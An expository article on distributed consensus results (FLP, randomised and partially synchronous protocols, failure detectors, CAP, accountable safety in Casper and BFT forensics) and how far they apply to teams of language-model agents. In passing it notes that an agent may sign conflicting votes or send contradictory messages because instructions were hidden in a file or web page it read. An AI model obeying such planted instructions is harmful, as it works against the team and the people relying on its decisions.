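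None of this contradicts the proof by Fischer and colleagues. Roughgarden points out that the proof also shows that every randomised protocol has a run that never ends. But such runs can have a total probability of zero, like an endless series of coin tosses that never comes up heads.

A shared coin, which shows every agent the same result, removes most of the delay. Even if some agent has already adopted an option, a fair coin matches it half the time, so the group needs only a few rounds on average. The agents need a way to produce a coin that nobody can predict or bias.

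Even a perfect shared coin also needs a suitable protocol. Aguilera and Toueg put one into Ben-Or's protocol and found that if a third or more of the agents may crash, a scheduler that can read all messages and memories has at least a 50% chance of preventing a decision forever. With three agents, the scheduler holds one back in the previous round until the other two have revealed the coin. It then lets the third agent enter the round preferring the opposite of the coin's result, so that two of the three now prefer it. The scheduler can then steer one agent to the coin's result and another to the opposite, so the next round starts with the group split again. The combination works if fewer than a third of the agents may crash, or if the scheduler cannot read messages and memories.

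Ben-Or's version for malicious agents needs more than 5f agents to tolerate f malicious ones, so it needs at least six to tolerate one. He didn't know whether fewer would be enough. In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, Bracha and Toueg (1985) studied networks where the order of message delivery is partly random, and found that agreement is possible there if more than two thirds of the agents are honest. The same limit applies to unsigned messages in a synchronous network.

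### Waiting for delays to settle

Agents can reach agreement without random coin flips under partial synchrony, in which a limit on message delay holds after some unknown time. Dwork and colleagues allowed the network to lose messages before that time. They also considered a variant in which the limit always holds but the designer doesn't know it.

Dwork and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler approach of guessing a time limit and counting every agent that misses it as faulty. The agreement guarantee covers only non-faulty agents. If the guess is too short, all the agents could soon count as faulty, and the protocol could let them decide anything without breaking its guarantee.

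Their solution has agents lock an option before anyone decides on it. The agents take turns as leader, and when only crashes are possible, each turn has four rounds:

1. Every agent tells the leader which options it can accept. An agent that has locked an option can accept only that one.
2. If the leader hears that n − f agents can accept the same option, it asks everyone to lock it.
3. Agents that receive the request lock the option and confirm. The leader decides once it has f + 1 confirmations.
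4. The agents tell one another about their locks. An agent releases its lock if it hears of a lock on a different option made in the same turn or a later one.

With four agents and at most one crash, a leader that decides to approve knows that at least two agents have locked approval. A later leader would need three agents willing to accept rejection, but at most two are free to do so. No agent can therefore lock rejection later, so the two agents never have a reason to release their locks. This argument does not depend on timing, so the group stays safe however late the messages are.

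Once messages arrive on time, the fourth round leaves the working agents with locks on at most one option, and the next working leader can decide. Every working agent decides within 4(n + 1) rounds of when messages start arriving on time, or 20 rounds for a group of four. Faster protocols now exist, and Gilbert and Lynch report that f + 2 rounds of punctual messages are necessary and sufficient, which would be three rounds here. Messages therefore need to keep arriving on time only until the group has decided.

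Under partial synchrony, the group may make no progress until delays settle. It also needs at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes, whereas a synchronous group can survive any number. If four agents had to tolerate two crashes, any two would have to be able to decide alone, so one pair could approve the change while the other rejected it.

### Guessing who has crashed

Agents cannot reliably tell whether another agent has crashed or is just slow, a problem that recurs in both proofs and protocols. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) handles this problem separately from the rest of the protocol by giving each agent a failure detector, a component that lists the agents it currently suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong and may change over time, and two agents' detectors may produce different lists.

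Even very poor detectors can guarantee that the group reaches a decision, as long as a majority of agents keep working and the detectors meet two conditions. First, every agent that crashes is eventually and permanently suspected by at least one working agent. Second, after some point, no working agent suspects one particular working agent. The detectors may keep wrongly suspecting all the other working agents, on and off, forever. In a companion paper, Chandra and colleagues proved that no weaker detector is enough, because any detector that makes agreement possible provides enough information to build one that meets both conditions.

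Most detectors use timeouts. Each agent regularly sends a message to show that it is still running. If B hears nothing from D for a certain time, it adds D to its list. If a message from D then arrives, B takes D off the list and waits longer next time. In a truly asynchronous system, B can keep listing D by mistake forever, because delays can keep growing faster than the waiting times. No detector can always meet the two conditions in such a system, because it would allow a protocol that Fischer and colleagues proved impossible. A detector is therefore a convenient way to state an assumption about timing, which somebody still has to check.

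If the assumption is false, Chandra and Toueg's protocol may never reach a decision, but it never produces conflicting ones. A working agent that everyone else wrongly suspects must still reach the same decision as the others. Isis, an early toolkit for distributed programs, instead forced suspected agents to crash, making the suspicion true. The other agents could then rely completely on their detectors, but the group lost a working member each time a detector was wrong.

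Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors apply only to crashes. A malicious agent could send, on time, the regular messages that show it is running, and lie in all its other messages.

Failure detectors also work well combined with random coin flips. Aguilera and Toueg (2003), in *Failure Detection and Randomization*, presented a protocol that always finishes if the detector is accurate and finishes with probability one if it is not. The protocol takes two rounds when nothing goes wrong, which they considered the most likely case in practice.

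### When the network splits

So far, every agent that was cut off could wait, but often it can't because a user is expecting an answer. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee three things at once: consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions (breaks that split the network into parts that cannot communicate). Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result became known as the CAP theorem.

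In their version, the service stores a value that users can read and change. Consistency means the service behaves as if a single machine handled all requests one at a time, so anyone who reads the value after a change has finished gets the new value or a later one. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer. Partition tolerance means both properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

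The proof splits the network into two halves. Suppose A and B run in one data centre, C and D run in another, and all four keep a record of whether the maintenance account has write access. The connection between the data centres fails. An administrator tells A to revoke the access, and A must eventually confirm that it has, because the service is available. A program then asks C whether the account has write access. C must also answer, but it has received the same messages as if nobody had revoked the access, so it wrongly answers yes.

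In an asynchronous system, C can also give an outdated answer when the connection is merely slow. C cannot tell a lost message from a late one, so if it must answer when a message is lost, it will sometimes answer before a late message arrives. An always-available service therefore cannot guarantee consistency even when no messages are lost.

Clocks and a known limit on delay help with this second problem but not the first. If one central machine holds the official value, C can query it and wait for the maximum round-trip time plus processing time. C uses its own copy only if no reply arrives by then, which means a message was lost. Gilbert and Lynch also described a version in which the machines keep resending updates, so that outdated answers stop within a set time after the network recovers. But while the network is split, C must still either give an answer that may be wrong or give none.

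People often confuse the CAP theorem with the result of Fischer and colleagues. Both show that an unreliable system cannot guarantee safety and liveness together, but neither directly implies the other. Fischer and colleagues assumed that every message eventually arrives, whereas the CAP theorem allows messages to be lost permanently. The CAP theorem also concerns storing a value that users can read and change, which is easier than reaching agreement.

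The two results also differ in how they treat an agent that nobody can reach. For Fischer and colleagues, an agent that never receives its messages counts as faulty, so the group can succeed without it. In the CAP theorem, the same agent is still working and has to give correct answers. The Paper Trail's *FLP and CAP aren't the same thing* (2012), a blog post whose author had once believed the theorems were equivalent, argues that this difference makes the CAP theorem much less surprising than Fischer and colleagues' result, because machines that cannot communicate obviously cannot keep each other up to date.

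"Pick two" is a misleading summary here too. Gilbert and Lynch showed that a service can have any two of the three properties, but they note in a later paper that partition tolerance is really a statement about the network. Operators can't rule out network failures, so they have to choose what the service does when one happens. Chubby, which Google's systems use to share small files and locks, puts consistency first and responds as well as the network allows. Web caches put responding first and may show an old copy of a page. A system can also make this choice separately for different requests. While the connection is down, the four agents could refuse to say whether the maintenance account has write access but still answer questions about last week's logs.

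## Proofs that can name the agents who broke an agreement

The protocols described so far guarantee agreement only while at most f agents are faulty. In a group of 100 agents with a quorum of 67, for example, 34 malicious agents can get the same request both approved and rejected. But a protocol can ensure that the 34 leave proof of what they did, so others can remove them or make their owners pay.

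The proof uses the overlap between quorums. Suppose one operator holds a certificate with 67 signatures approving the change to the maintenance account, and another holds a certificate from the same vote with 67 signatures rejecting it. That makes 134 signatures from 100 agents, so at least 34 agents signed both. Honest agents sign only one option and nobody can forge a signature, so every agent that signed both broke the rules. Anyone can identify them by comparing the two certificates, without trusting any of the agents. The proof holds regardless of how late the messages were or how many agents were malicious.

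Accountable safety requires proof of which agents broke the agreement after every possible conflict, including conflicts that develop over several votes. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) defines it using a judge, a procedure that takes the evidence for two conflicting decisions and returns a list of agents. The list must contain at least a stated number of agents, here 34, and must never include an honest one.

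### Replaying an agent's log

Evidence of rule-breaking can include messages other than votes. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built *PeerReview*, a system that works with many kinds of protocol. Each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, in a form that reveals any later change. Any other computer can ask for the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software. If the log contains a message that the reference copy would not have sent, the log is proof of a fault, which anyone can check by repeating the replay.

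In one example, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It lends 8 to one client, then 5 to another before getting any back. Each client sees a normal reply, and only the two replies together show that the server promised more than it had.

PeerReview counts a computer as exposed if there is proof against it, and as suspected if it has not acknowledged a message. The network may have delayed the message, so a suspected computer can clear itself by answering. Until it does, the others can refuse to deal with it.

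Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability is not enough where a fault does irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file. Catching every fault also requires a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the system to hundreds of computers. The system can be much larger if its users accept some chance of missing a fault.

### Making rule-breakers pay

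In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, Buterin and Griffith (2017) describe a system that uses proof of guilt to fine rule-breakers. They designed it for Ethereum, a blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly). Each voting member, called a validator, puts down a deposit, and its vote counts in proportion to that deposit. If anyone submits proof that a validator broke a voting rule, the validator loses its whole deposit and the submitter gets a small reward.

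Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals in the record. If the record splits into branches, checkpoints on different branches compete. A vote is a signed link from one checkpoint to a later one on the same branch, and a link counts once validators with two thirds of the deposits have signed it. A checkpoint becomes final when a chain of such links leads to it from the start of the record and one more link joins it to the next checkpoint. Casper has two rules:

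1. A validator must not sign two different votes for checkpoints at the same height.
2. A validator must not sign a link that starts before another of its links and ends after it.

Suppose the checkpoint at height 5 on one branch is final, so a link joins it to height 6. A checkpoint at the same height or higher on another branch can become final too only if a chain of links leads to it. If one of those links ends at height 5 or 6, two groups with two thirds of the deposits each voted for different checkpoints at that height. The validators who belong to both groups hold at least a third of the deposits, and they broke the first rule. If no link ends at either height, the chain must skip both, for example with a link from 4 to 7. This link starts before the link from 5 to 6 and ends after it, so everyone who signed both broke the second rule.

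Each offence consists of two signed votes, which anyone can check without knowing the rest of the record. Buterin and Griffith dropped two earlier rules to achieve this. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) notes that other researchers have checked the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

The threat of losing a deposit deters validators only until they withdraw it. Validators that held two thirds of the deposits could withdraw their money and then sign a conflicting version of the old record without penalty. Casper therefore locks a departing validator's deposit for about four months. It also relies on users to check the record every month or two and reject any version that reverses a checkpoint they know to be final.

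### Small differences that destroy the evidence

The agents at fault are easiest to identify when two conflicting certificates come from the same vote. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, who designed the accountable protocol Polygraph, pointed out that conflicts can also arise while a group is changing leaders, even if no agent votes twice in the same round.

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT). Suppose 34 of 100 agents are malicious. They and 33 honest agents sign commit messages to approve a request, and one honest agent carries it out. A new leader then takes over and asks all the agents what they have committed to. The other 33 honest agents truthfully report that they never committed to the approval, and the 34 malicious agents falsely report the same. The new leader now has 67 reports of no commitment,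 and the group rejects the request.

The 67 commit messages and the 67 reports still share at least 34 signers, and each of these signed a commitment and later denied it. A single honest agent that kept the reports can supply the missing half of the proof.

Whether such proof exists depends on details that don't affect a protocol's ordinary guarantees. Sheng and colleagues analysed variants of several protocols, including HotStuff, which needs less communication than PBFT to change leaders. Their results below are for a group of 100 agents, 34 of them malicious.

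| Protocol | Records needed | Agents provably guilty |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT, all messages signed | one honest agent's | 34 |
| PBFT, some messages with authentication codes instead | no records are enough | 0 |
| HotStuff, each vote gives the round of the earlier certificate it relies on | one honest agent's | 34 |
| HotStuff, each vote contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the leader's supporting certificate | 34 honest agents' | 34 |
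| HotStuff, votes mention no earlier certificate | all honest agents' | 1 |
| Algorand, in which a randomly chosen committee votes | no records are enough | 0 |

An authentication code takes less computation than a signature, but the sender and recipient share the same secret key. The recipient can therefore verify who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have produced the code too. In HotStuff, a new leader does not pass on every agent's report, so if votes also omit the certificate they rely on, nobody can show whether an agent that changed its vote had a legitimate reason.

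Polygraph can identify at least a third of the agents as culprits after a conflict, but its communication grows as the fourth power of the number of agents. Its designers argued that PBFT could not be accountable without major changes. Sheng and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on a narrow definition of accountability, under which the two agents that disagree must find the culprits by themselves. If they may ask other honest agents for records, PBFT's signed messages are enough to identify the culprits.

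Accountability is also a reason to prefer the one-third limit to the higher tolerance available in a synchronous network. In such a network, signatures let a group of 101 agents withstand 50 malicious ones, but a certificate can then require at most 51 signatures. Two certificates may therefore have only one signer in common. Sheng and colleagues proved that no protocol with this tolerance can guarantee identifying more than one culprit, even with every honest agent's records.

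Protocols designed only for crashes often rely on simple majorities. Two majorities may share only one agent, so a single malicious agent can make the honest ones disagree. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) shows how to modify Raft and Paxos, the two dominant protocols of this type, so that an audit of the agents' records identifies at least one culprit after any conflict.

### When members come and go

A quorum of 67 makes sense only if the group expects about 100 members to take part. Some networks, such as Bitcoin, have no expected number of participants and keep running however many of their computers are online.

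Neu and colleagues proved that if members may go offline at any time, no protocol can guarantee both that the group keeps making decisions and that a conflict between decisions exposes at least one culprit. They call this the availability-accountability dilemma. It holds no matter how small a share of malicious agents the protocol is meant to withstand, even if every agent has a known key and every message arrives on time.

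To see why, divide 100 agents into two groups of 50, P and Q, and consider four cases:

1. The agents in P are honest and online, and those in Q are offline. P has to decide without them, and approves a request.
2. The agents in Q are honest and online, and those in P are offline. Q receives a conflicting request and approves that instead.
3. Everyone is online, but the agents in Q are malicious. They ignore P and privately act out the second case, while P does what it did in the first.
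4. Everyone is online, but the agents in P are malicious. They ignore Q and privately act out the first case, while Q does what it did in the second.

The last two cases produce the same two signed records. A judge would have to name agents from Q in the third case and from P in the fourth, but cannot tell the two cases apart. No agent has signed contradictory messages, and each record looks like the work of honest agents that heard nothing because the others were offline. In a blockchain whose members follow the longest chain of blocks, the malicious half would carry out this attack by building a private chain and revealing it later.

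As a remedy, Neu and colleagues propose keeping two records. The available record keeps growing even when many members are offline, and it is reliable as long as the network works and fewer than half of the online members are malicious. Every few minutes, the members vote on a checkpoint using an accountable protocol that requires votes from two thirds of all members. The accountable record contains everything up to the latest checkpoint. If two checkpoints conflict, at least a third of the members can be proven to have broken the protocol. However, the accountable record stops growing whenever too few honest members are online.

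Users can then choose which record to rely on. Neu and colleagues suggest that a coffee shop might accept a small risk that a payment is reversed, while a car dealer would rather wait. A team of AI agents could similarly delete old log files based on the available record, but wait for a checkpoint before changing write access.

A test of the design used 4,100 nodes in ten regions of Amazon's cloud, with five minutes between checkpoints. When a quarter of the nodes attacked, the available record grew more slowly but still steadily, and the accountable record kept catching up with only occasional delays. Each run lasted about 40 minutes, and the attackers followed a fixed strategy.

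### Blame for stalling

Malicious agents can also do damage by staying silent, which leaves no signatures to compare. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) shows when a group can still prove who stalled it. The paper sets a deadline for each decision, so that a stall becomes a definite failure.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also needed a new assumption about timing, which they call x-partial synchrony. Messages may be late for at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long stretch of time. The network is synchronous if x is 0 and partially synchronous if x is 1. For protocols that also keep the usual one-third guarantees under partial synchrony, they proved that accountability for stalling is possible if and only if x is less than 1/2 and fewer than half the agents are malicious. Accountable safety requires neither condition, and suitable protocols provide it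 under partial synchrony even if all but two agents are malicious.

The limit on malicious agents exists because two groups of equal size can make the same accusations against each other. If 50 malicious agents out of 100 stop communicating with the 50 honest ones, any evidence that could be used to convict the malicious half could also be used to convict the honest half.

The limit on delay has a similar explanation. Suppose 34 agents are silent all morning and a different 34 are silent all afternoon, so the agents never reach their quorum of 67. The network may have cut off the first group that morning while the second group was malicious in the afternoon, or the first group may have been malicious and the second cut off. The honest agents receive the same messages in both cases.

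If the network works more than half the time, the agents can find culprits by keeping count. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden divide time into periods long enough that each probably includes at least one honest leader. The agents share signed logs, and each agent blames those whose expected votes are missing. When the network works, honest agents never blame one another. If the network works and the leader is honest but the group still makes no progress, all the honest agents blame the same malicious agents, who make up at least a third of the group.

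A simple rule would be to convict any agent that a majority blames in more than half of the periods. This never convicts an honest agent, because a majority can blame an honest agent only while the network is failing. However, the malicious agents could take turns being silent, so that none is blamed in half of the periods.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore discard suspicious periods before counting. For each period, they list the agents that a majority blames. They keep the period only if its list contains at least a third of the group and overlaps with the lists of at least half the periods, by at least a sixth of the group in each case. Periods in which the network worked always pass. Their lists contain only malicious agents, who make up less than half the group, so any two lists that each contain a third of the group must have at least a sixth of the group in common.

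In most of the remaining periods, the network worked and at least a third of the group was correctly listed. Each of the other periods must overlap with one of these, so at least a sixth of the group was correctly listed in it too. On average, then, at least a quarter of the group was both malicious and listed. Since less than half the group is malicious, at least one malicious agent must be listed in more than half of the remaining periods, and the rule convicts it.

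A more general version of the rule identifies more agents. If up to 40 of 100 agents may be malicious, this version finds about 34 of them when the network always works and about 27 when the network fails a third of the time.

Even so, this evidence is weaker than a pair of contradictory signatures. It is the testimony of a majority, which is reliable only if most agents are honest and the network worked most of the time, and a judge cannot check either condition from the testimony itself. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider the timing assumption plausible for the internet over stretches of tens of hours, so a verdict could take days. With language-model agents, the time limits would also have to allow for how long an agent takes to generate a response.

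An attacker can escape blame by withholding messages from only a few agents. Suppose D answers A and C but not B. When B complains, A and C can't tell whether D is withholding messages or B is lying. In *Vigil*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved that other agents can never distinguish a lone attacker from an honest agent if the attacker withholds messages from at most f honest agents. Their protocol can catch an attacker that does this to more than f. It accuses an agent only if a majority supports the accusation, because lost messages also cause complaints. In their tests with 2% of messages lost, requiring only f + 1 accusations led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest agents, compared with 0.002% when a majority was required.

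Ethereum penalises stalling without proof of guilt. Under Buterin and Griffith's "inactivity leak", validators that do not vote gradually lose their deposits until those still voting hold two thirds of the total. Honest validators cut off by a network failure lose money too. The leak also creates an exception to Casper's accountable safety, because two conflicting checkpoints can become final without anyone breaking a voting rule. This can happen if the network stays split long enough for each branch to drain the deposits of the validators missing from it, until the voters on each branch hold two thirds of that branch's remaining deposits.

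### Wrong judgments and unknown owners

The proofs about conflicting decisions can identify only agents that sign a combination of messages that no honest agent would sign. Suppose 67 of 100 language-model agents misread a request and approve a change that destroys data. With such an epistemic fault, they produce one valid certificate and no contradictory signatures, just as they would for a good decision.

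Replaying an agent's log cannot expose every kind of misbehavior. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log may be consistent with its software, so only outside information, such as reports from nearby stations, can reveal the error. They also point out that an agent can defeat a protocol's purpose without breaking its rules. If a shared storage system allows members to contribute no storage, replay cannot expose those who contribute none.

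Replay also requires deterministic software, as PBFT does. A language model may approve a request the first time and reject it on replay, so a mismatch does not prove that the agent cheated. Even a replay that matched would show only that the model produced the answer, which may still be wrong.

Contradictory signatures prove that something broke the rules, but they don't show why. An agent may sign both options because its owner told it to, because an attacker planted instructions in a file it read, or because it restarted and lost the record of its first vote.

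The signatures also identify only cryptographic keys. Haeberlen and colleagues assume that each key belongs to a unique identity, because otherwise a computer caught misbehaving could return under a new name. If one company runs all 34 guilty agents, the proof lists 34 keys but not the company. Casper can impose its penalty without knowing who owns a key, because the deposit is already in the system. But a validator loses its deposit even if a thief copied its key and signed the second vote.

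## The argument that these proofs bind language-model agents

The theorems described so far concern abstract machines, so showing that they limit teams of language-model agents requires a further argument. Kiran Gopinathan makes the most direct attempt in the essay *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, which the programming newsletter TLDR (2026) listed on 15 April 2026. Gopinathan is a research scientist at the Basis Research Institute and specialises in formal verification, the use of computers to construct proofs that software is correct.

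She was answering colleagues who thought the best way to coordinate agents was to "just wait a few months" for better models. She accepts that poor coordination keeps current teams of agents from building large software by themselves, and that the next models will be smarter. But she argues that smarter models will still have coordination problems, because the theorems about agreement hold however intelligent the agents are.

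### From a prompt to a consensus problem

Suppose a user asks a team of agents for an app to track recipes. Gopinathan calls the prompt P and writes Φ(P) for the set of all programs consistent with it. This set has many members, because a prompt in ordinary language always leaves some choices open. Each of the n agents writes one component, φ₁ to φₙ, and the components fit together only if

there is a program φ in Φ(P) such that every φᵢ refines φ,

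where "refines" means that the component correctly implements its part of φ. If the agent that writes the network code picks a library with an unusual way of returning data, for example, the agent that assembles the app has to build around that choice. Gopinathan concludes that the agents face a consensus problem, since they must settle on one program while all working at once.

This is true of only some choices. The formula requires only that a suitable φ exists, so agents whose components never interact can choose independently. Even where components interact, the agents may not need to exchange messages. Fischer and colleagues had to exclude the trivial protocol in which every agent always picks the same option, and their proof relies on starting states that differ in one agent's preference. If all the agents start from the same prompt and fill its gaps by the same fixed rule, they agree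 without communicating. A planner can achieve much the same by writing down the main choices before dividing the work.

The consensus problem returns when a choice depends on something one agent learns during the work. The agent writing the network code may find that the planned library doesn't work on phones, while another finds that the alternative doesn't work with the database. The agents then start with different private information, as in the theorems, and have to combine it.

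### Late messages and hung tools

Gopinathan argues that agent teams are asynchronous because an agent reads a message only when it finishes its current reasoning or its current tool stops running, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Agents also crash. She counts an agent as crashed if its process dies or if it starts a tool that never finishes, such as a script with an accidental endless loop. Some agents shut down their own process by mistake.

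Both observations are fair, but the operator can change the situation the first one describes. Language-model agents run inside a harness, a program that passes them messages and carries out their tool calls. The harness can stop any tool after ten minutes and show the agent its messages. But if the operator treats every agent that misses the deadline as crashed, a busy hour at the company that runs the model could push the number of "crashed" agents above f. Assuming only partial synchrony is safer, because a busy hour then only delays the decision. Most deployments with timeouts probably meet that assumption, and the theorem of Fischer and colleagues does not apply to them. Gopinathan calls partial synchrony the standard way around the theorem, though she describes it as placing upper limits on delays. Under partial synchrony, the limit may in fact be unknown or may not hold yet.

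The theorem also doesn't explain every team that fails to agree. Berdoz and colleagues ran their agents in synchronous rounds, so the lower rate of agreement they measured in larger groups must have another cause. The theorem probably doesn't explain a pattern that Gopinathan often sees either, in which one agent makes a design decision, another reverts it and picks something else, and the two continue indefinitely. In the theorem, a decision is final by definition, and a run goes on forever only if messages arrive at exactly the wrong moments. Two agents that keep undoing each other's work usually lack a rule, such as "the first version merged stands".

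*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues for rejecting the classical model because its assumptions are incompatible with agents that keep refining their answers as they read one another's reasoning. This is a real difference, but a harness can record an agent's vote once and ignore later changes. This requires choosing when to record the vote, which affects how good the answer is.

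Gopinathan also suggests using a command such as `ps`, which lists running processes, as a simple failure detector for agents on one machine. She notes that an agent stuck in an endless tool call still has a running process, so the others would never suspect it. The detectors that make agreement possible, however, must eventually suspect every crashed agent. A timeout on progress would catch the stuck agent, but it would sometimes suspect one that is only slow.

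Her statement of the theorem needs two corrections. She writes that no deterministic protocol can ensure consensus "in bounded time", but the result is stronger, because no such protocol can ensure a decision even with unlimited time. She also defines a safe outcome as well-formed software that meets the user's specification. The theorem's definition of safety is much weaker, since agents satisfy it if they all settle on the same app, even one that loses recipes.

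### Whether sampling provides a way out

The theorem covers only deterministic protocols, but language models normally choose their words by random sampling. Gopinathan states the theorem for deterministic protocols, then concludes that no multi-agent system can ever guarantee both safety and liveness. That doesn't follow, because agents that use Ben-Or's coin-tossing protocol agree with probability one. Her conclusion holds only if "guarantee" means success in every possible run, including runs with a total probability of zero.

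But sampling alone doesn't give a team this benefit. The random choices have to occur at the right point in a suitable protocol and be able to break a deadlock. Suppose four agents are split two against two, and each has to pick an option at random. With fair, independent coins, all four match with a probability of one in eight. Now suppose each agent instead uses a language model that has the whole discussion in its context and repeats the agent's earlier preference 95% of the time. The chance of a match falls to 2 × 0.95² × 0.05², or about 1 in 222. If the provider turns sampling off, the agents may repeat their preferences forever, and the theorem applies in full.

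Agents that share a model may also fail to produce independent coin flips, since they tend to lean the same way. The shared leaning can help in this protocol. If each of the four agents picks approval 95% of the time, regardless of its earlier views, all four match about 81% of the time. But an attacker with a copy of the model can predict or influence their picks. An operator can avoid both problems by having the harness draw the flips from an ordinary random number generator.

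### Misread prompts as Byzantine faults

Gopinathan's second mapping treats an agent that misunderstands the prompt as a Byzantine agent, because it unintentionally works against the others. She infers that consensus is impossible if more than (n − 1)/3 of the n agents misunderstand the prompt, and calls this a hard limit that better models cannot change.

She states the underlying theorem as requiring n > 3f + 1, which is slightly too strict. Lamport and colleagues proved that n = 3f + 1 is enough, so four agents can tolerate one traitor, as her own figure of (n − 1)/3 implies. She also leaves out that the theorem assumes unsigned messages. In a synchronous network, a vote can work with any honest majority if messages are signed.

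The larger problem with the argument is that misreading a prompt is much milder than the worst case the proofs assume. The proof that three agents cannot tolerate one liar depends on an agent that tells the others different things, or misquotes them. An agent that takes "track recipes" to mean "find restaurants" will normally tell everyone the same thing. If all the agents hear the same votes and follow the majority, they will agree however many of them have misread the prompt, and they will choose the correct reading as long as more than half of them share it. A group of 100 could then tolerate 49 such misreadings instead of 33. Even above the one-third limit, the theorem shows only that some behaviour by the faulty agents would defeat the group, not that ordinary mistakes would.

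The limit also depends on what the group has to achieve. *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem* (1983) describes an easier version of the problem that has approximate solutions even when more than a third of the agents are faulty. The full limit is still a sensible assumption where an attacker might take over an agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, because that agent may well send contradictory messages on purpose.

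Another problem with the mapping is that ambiguity in a prompt is not a fault. By Gopinathan's definition, every program in Φ(P) is consistent with the prompt, so if two agents choose different programs from the set, neither has misread the prompt. They are non-faulty agents with different preferences, which is the normal starting point of a consensus problem. An ambiguous prompt therefore does not use up any of the f faults that the group can tolerate. In another respect, counting misreadings as faults is too optimistic, because agents that share a model may misread a prompt in the same way and easily agree on the wrong program.

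Gopinathan advises using tests, static analysis (automatic checks of code without running it) and formal verification to turn misreadings into crashes. An agent whose code fails a test has to stop or try again, so it can't pass its mistake on to the others. This helps because, under partial synchrony, a group needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes, compared with 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine agents. But it works only for misreadings that the tests detect. Gopinathan argues that nothing short of code specifies a program completely, which means no ordinary set of tests can catch every misreading. If an agent writes the tests from the same prompt, they may contain the same mistake as the code.

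### A single supervisor

Many teams avoid negotiation by letting one agent or program make the final decision, usually about what enters a shared code repository. Gopinathan argues that this hides the problem without solving it, because when this supervisor accepts one design, agents that built on a different one have to redo their work.

A team of agents can lose work and still agree. If every agent treats the repository's main branch as the decision, the team has a single answer at any moment. But the team gives up fault tolerance. If the supervisor hangs, nobody can decide anything, and if it misreads the prompt, its mistake becomes the team's decision. An operator can reduce the first risk by running the repository on several machines with an existing agreement protocol such as Raft, so that ordinary software solves the consensus problem instead of the language models. Gopinathan concedes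 that people already ship software without thinking about any of this, but argues that they have chosen a way of resolving conflicts whether they know it or not, and would do better to choose it deliberately.

### Tests of the analogy on coding teams

Gopinathan's essay contains no experiments. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the broader idea that theories of distributed computing predict how teams of language models behave. They based that idea on four properties that such teams share with computer networks, which they call independence, communication, concurrency and fallibility.

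Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team completed 20 programming subtasks, for example to build a library of mathematical functions. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the highly serial version, 16 depended on others.

The first experiment assigned the subtasks in advance and compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

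1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel tasks and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel tasks, most teams fell short of the limit, though the shortfall was not significant for teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and had to coordinate by exchanging messages.

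| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents choose subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organising team was therefore slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work, and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. Their one advantage, also expected from distributed computing, was that others could pick up the remaining work when one agent was slow. Teams also cost more to run. On serial tasks assigned in advance, they used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) to work 1.13 times as fast.

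These results support the analogy for dividing up work, but they don't test the theorems about agreement. The experiment didn't make any agent crash or lie, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave fault tolerance to future work. They also concede that agents communicate in natural language, which can be ambiguous, while computers use fixed formats, and that a language model's failures may be intermittent and involve errors of meaning. The experiment favours assigning work in advance, but not necessarily using a supervisor, because no language model had to assign tasks while the work went on.

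### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

A team can also fail without any faulty agent. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives exact conditions for two such failures.

In the first, the team lacks a fact that it needs. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions when the world is in state x, and let y be everything the team can observe. The team can always act validly if and only if, for every possible y, at least one action belongs to C(x) for every state x that would produce y. If two states look the same but require different actions, any choice is wrong in at least one of them. Discussion doesn't help, because messages based only on what the agents already know add no information. If k states look alike and no two share a valid action, even a team that chooses at random cannot guarantee a success rate above 1/k. The proof is short and resembles the argument about three agents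 and one liar, in which an honest agent could not tell two cases apart. Unlike the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, it covers agents that sample.

Heng tested this with logs in which three teams committed, reverted and re-applied changes to a shared setting. The model had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, three answers were possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, whether it reasoned longer, worked with a second agent as verifier or took the majority answer from five attempts. Random guessing would get about 13 right. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

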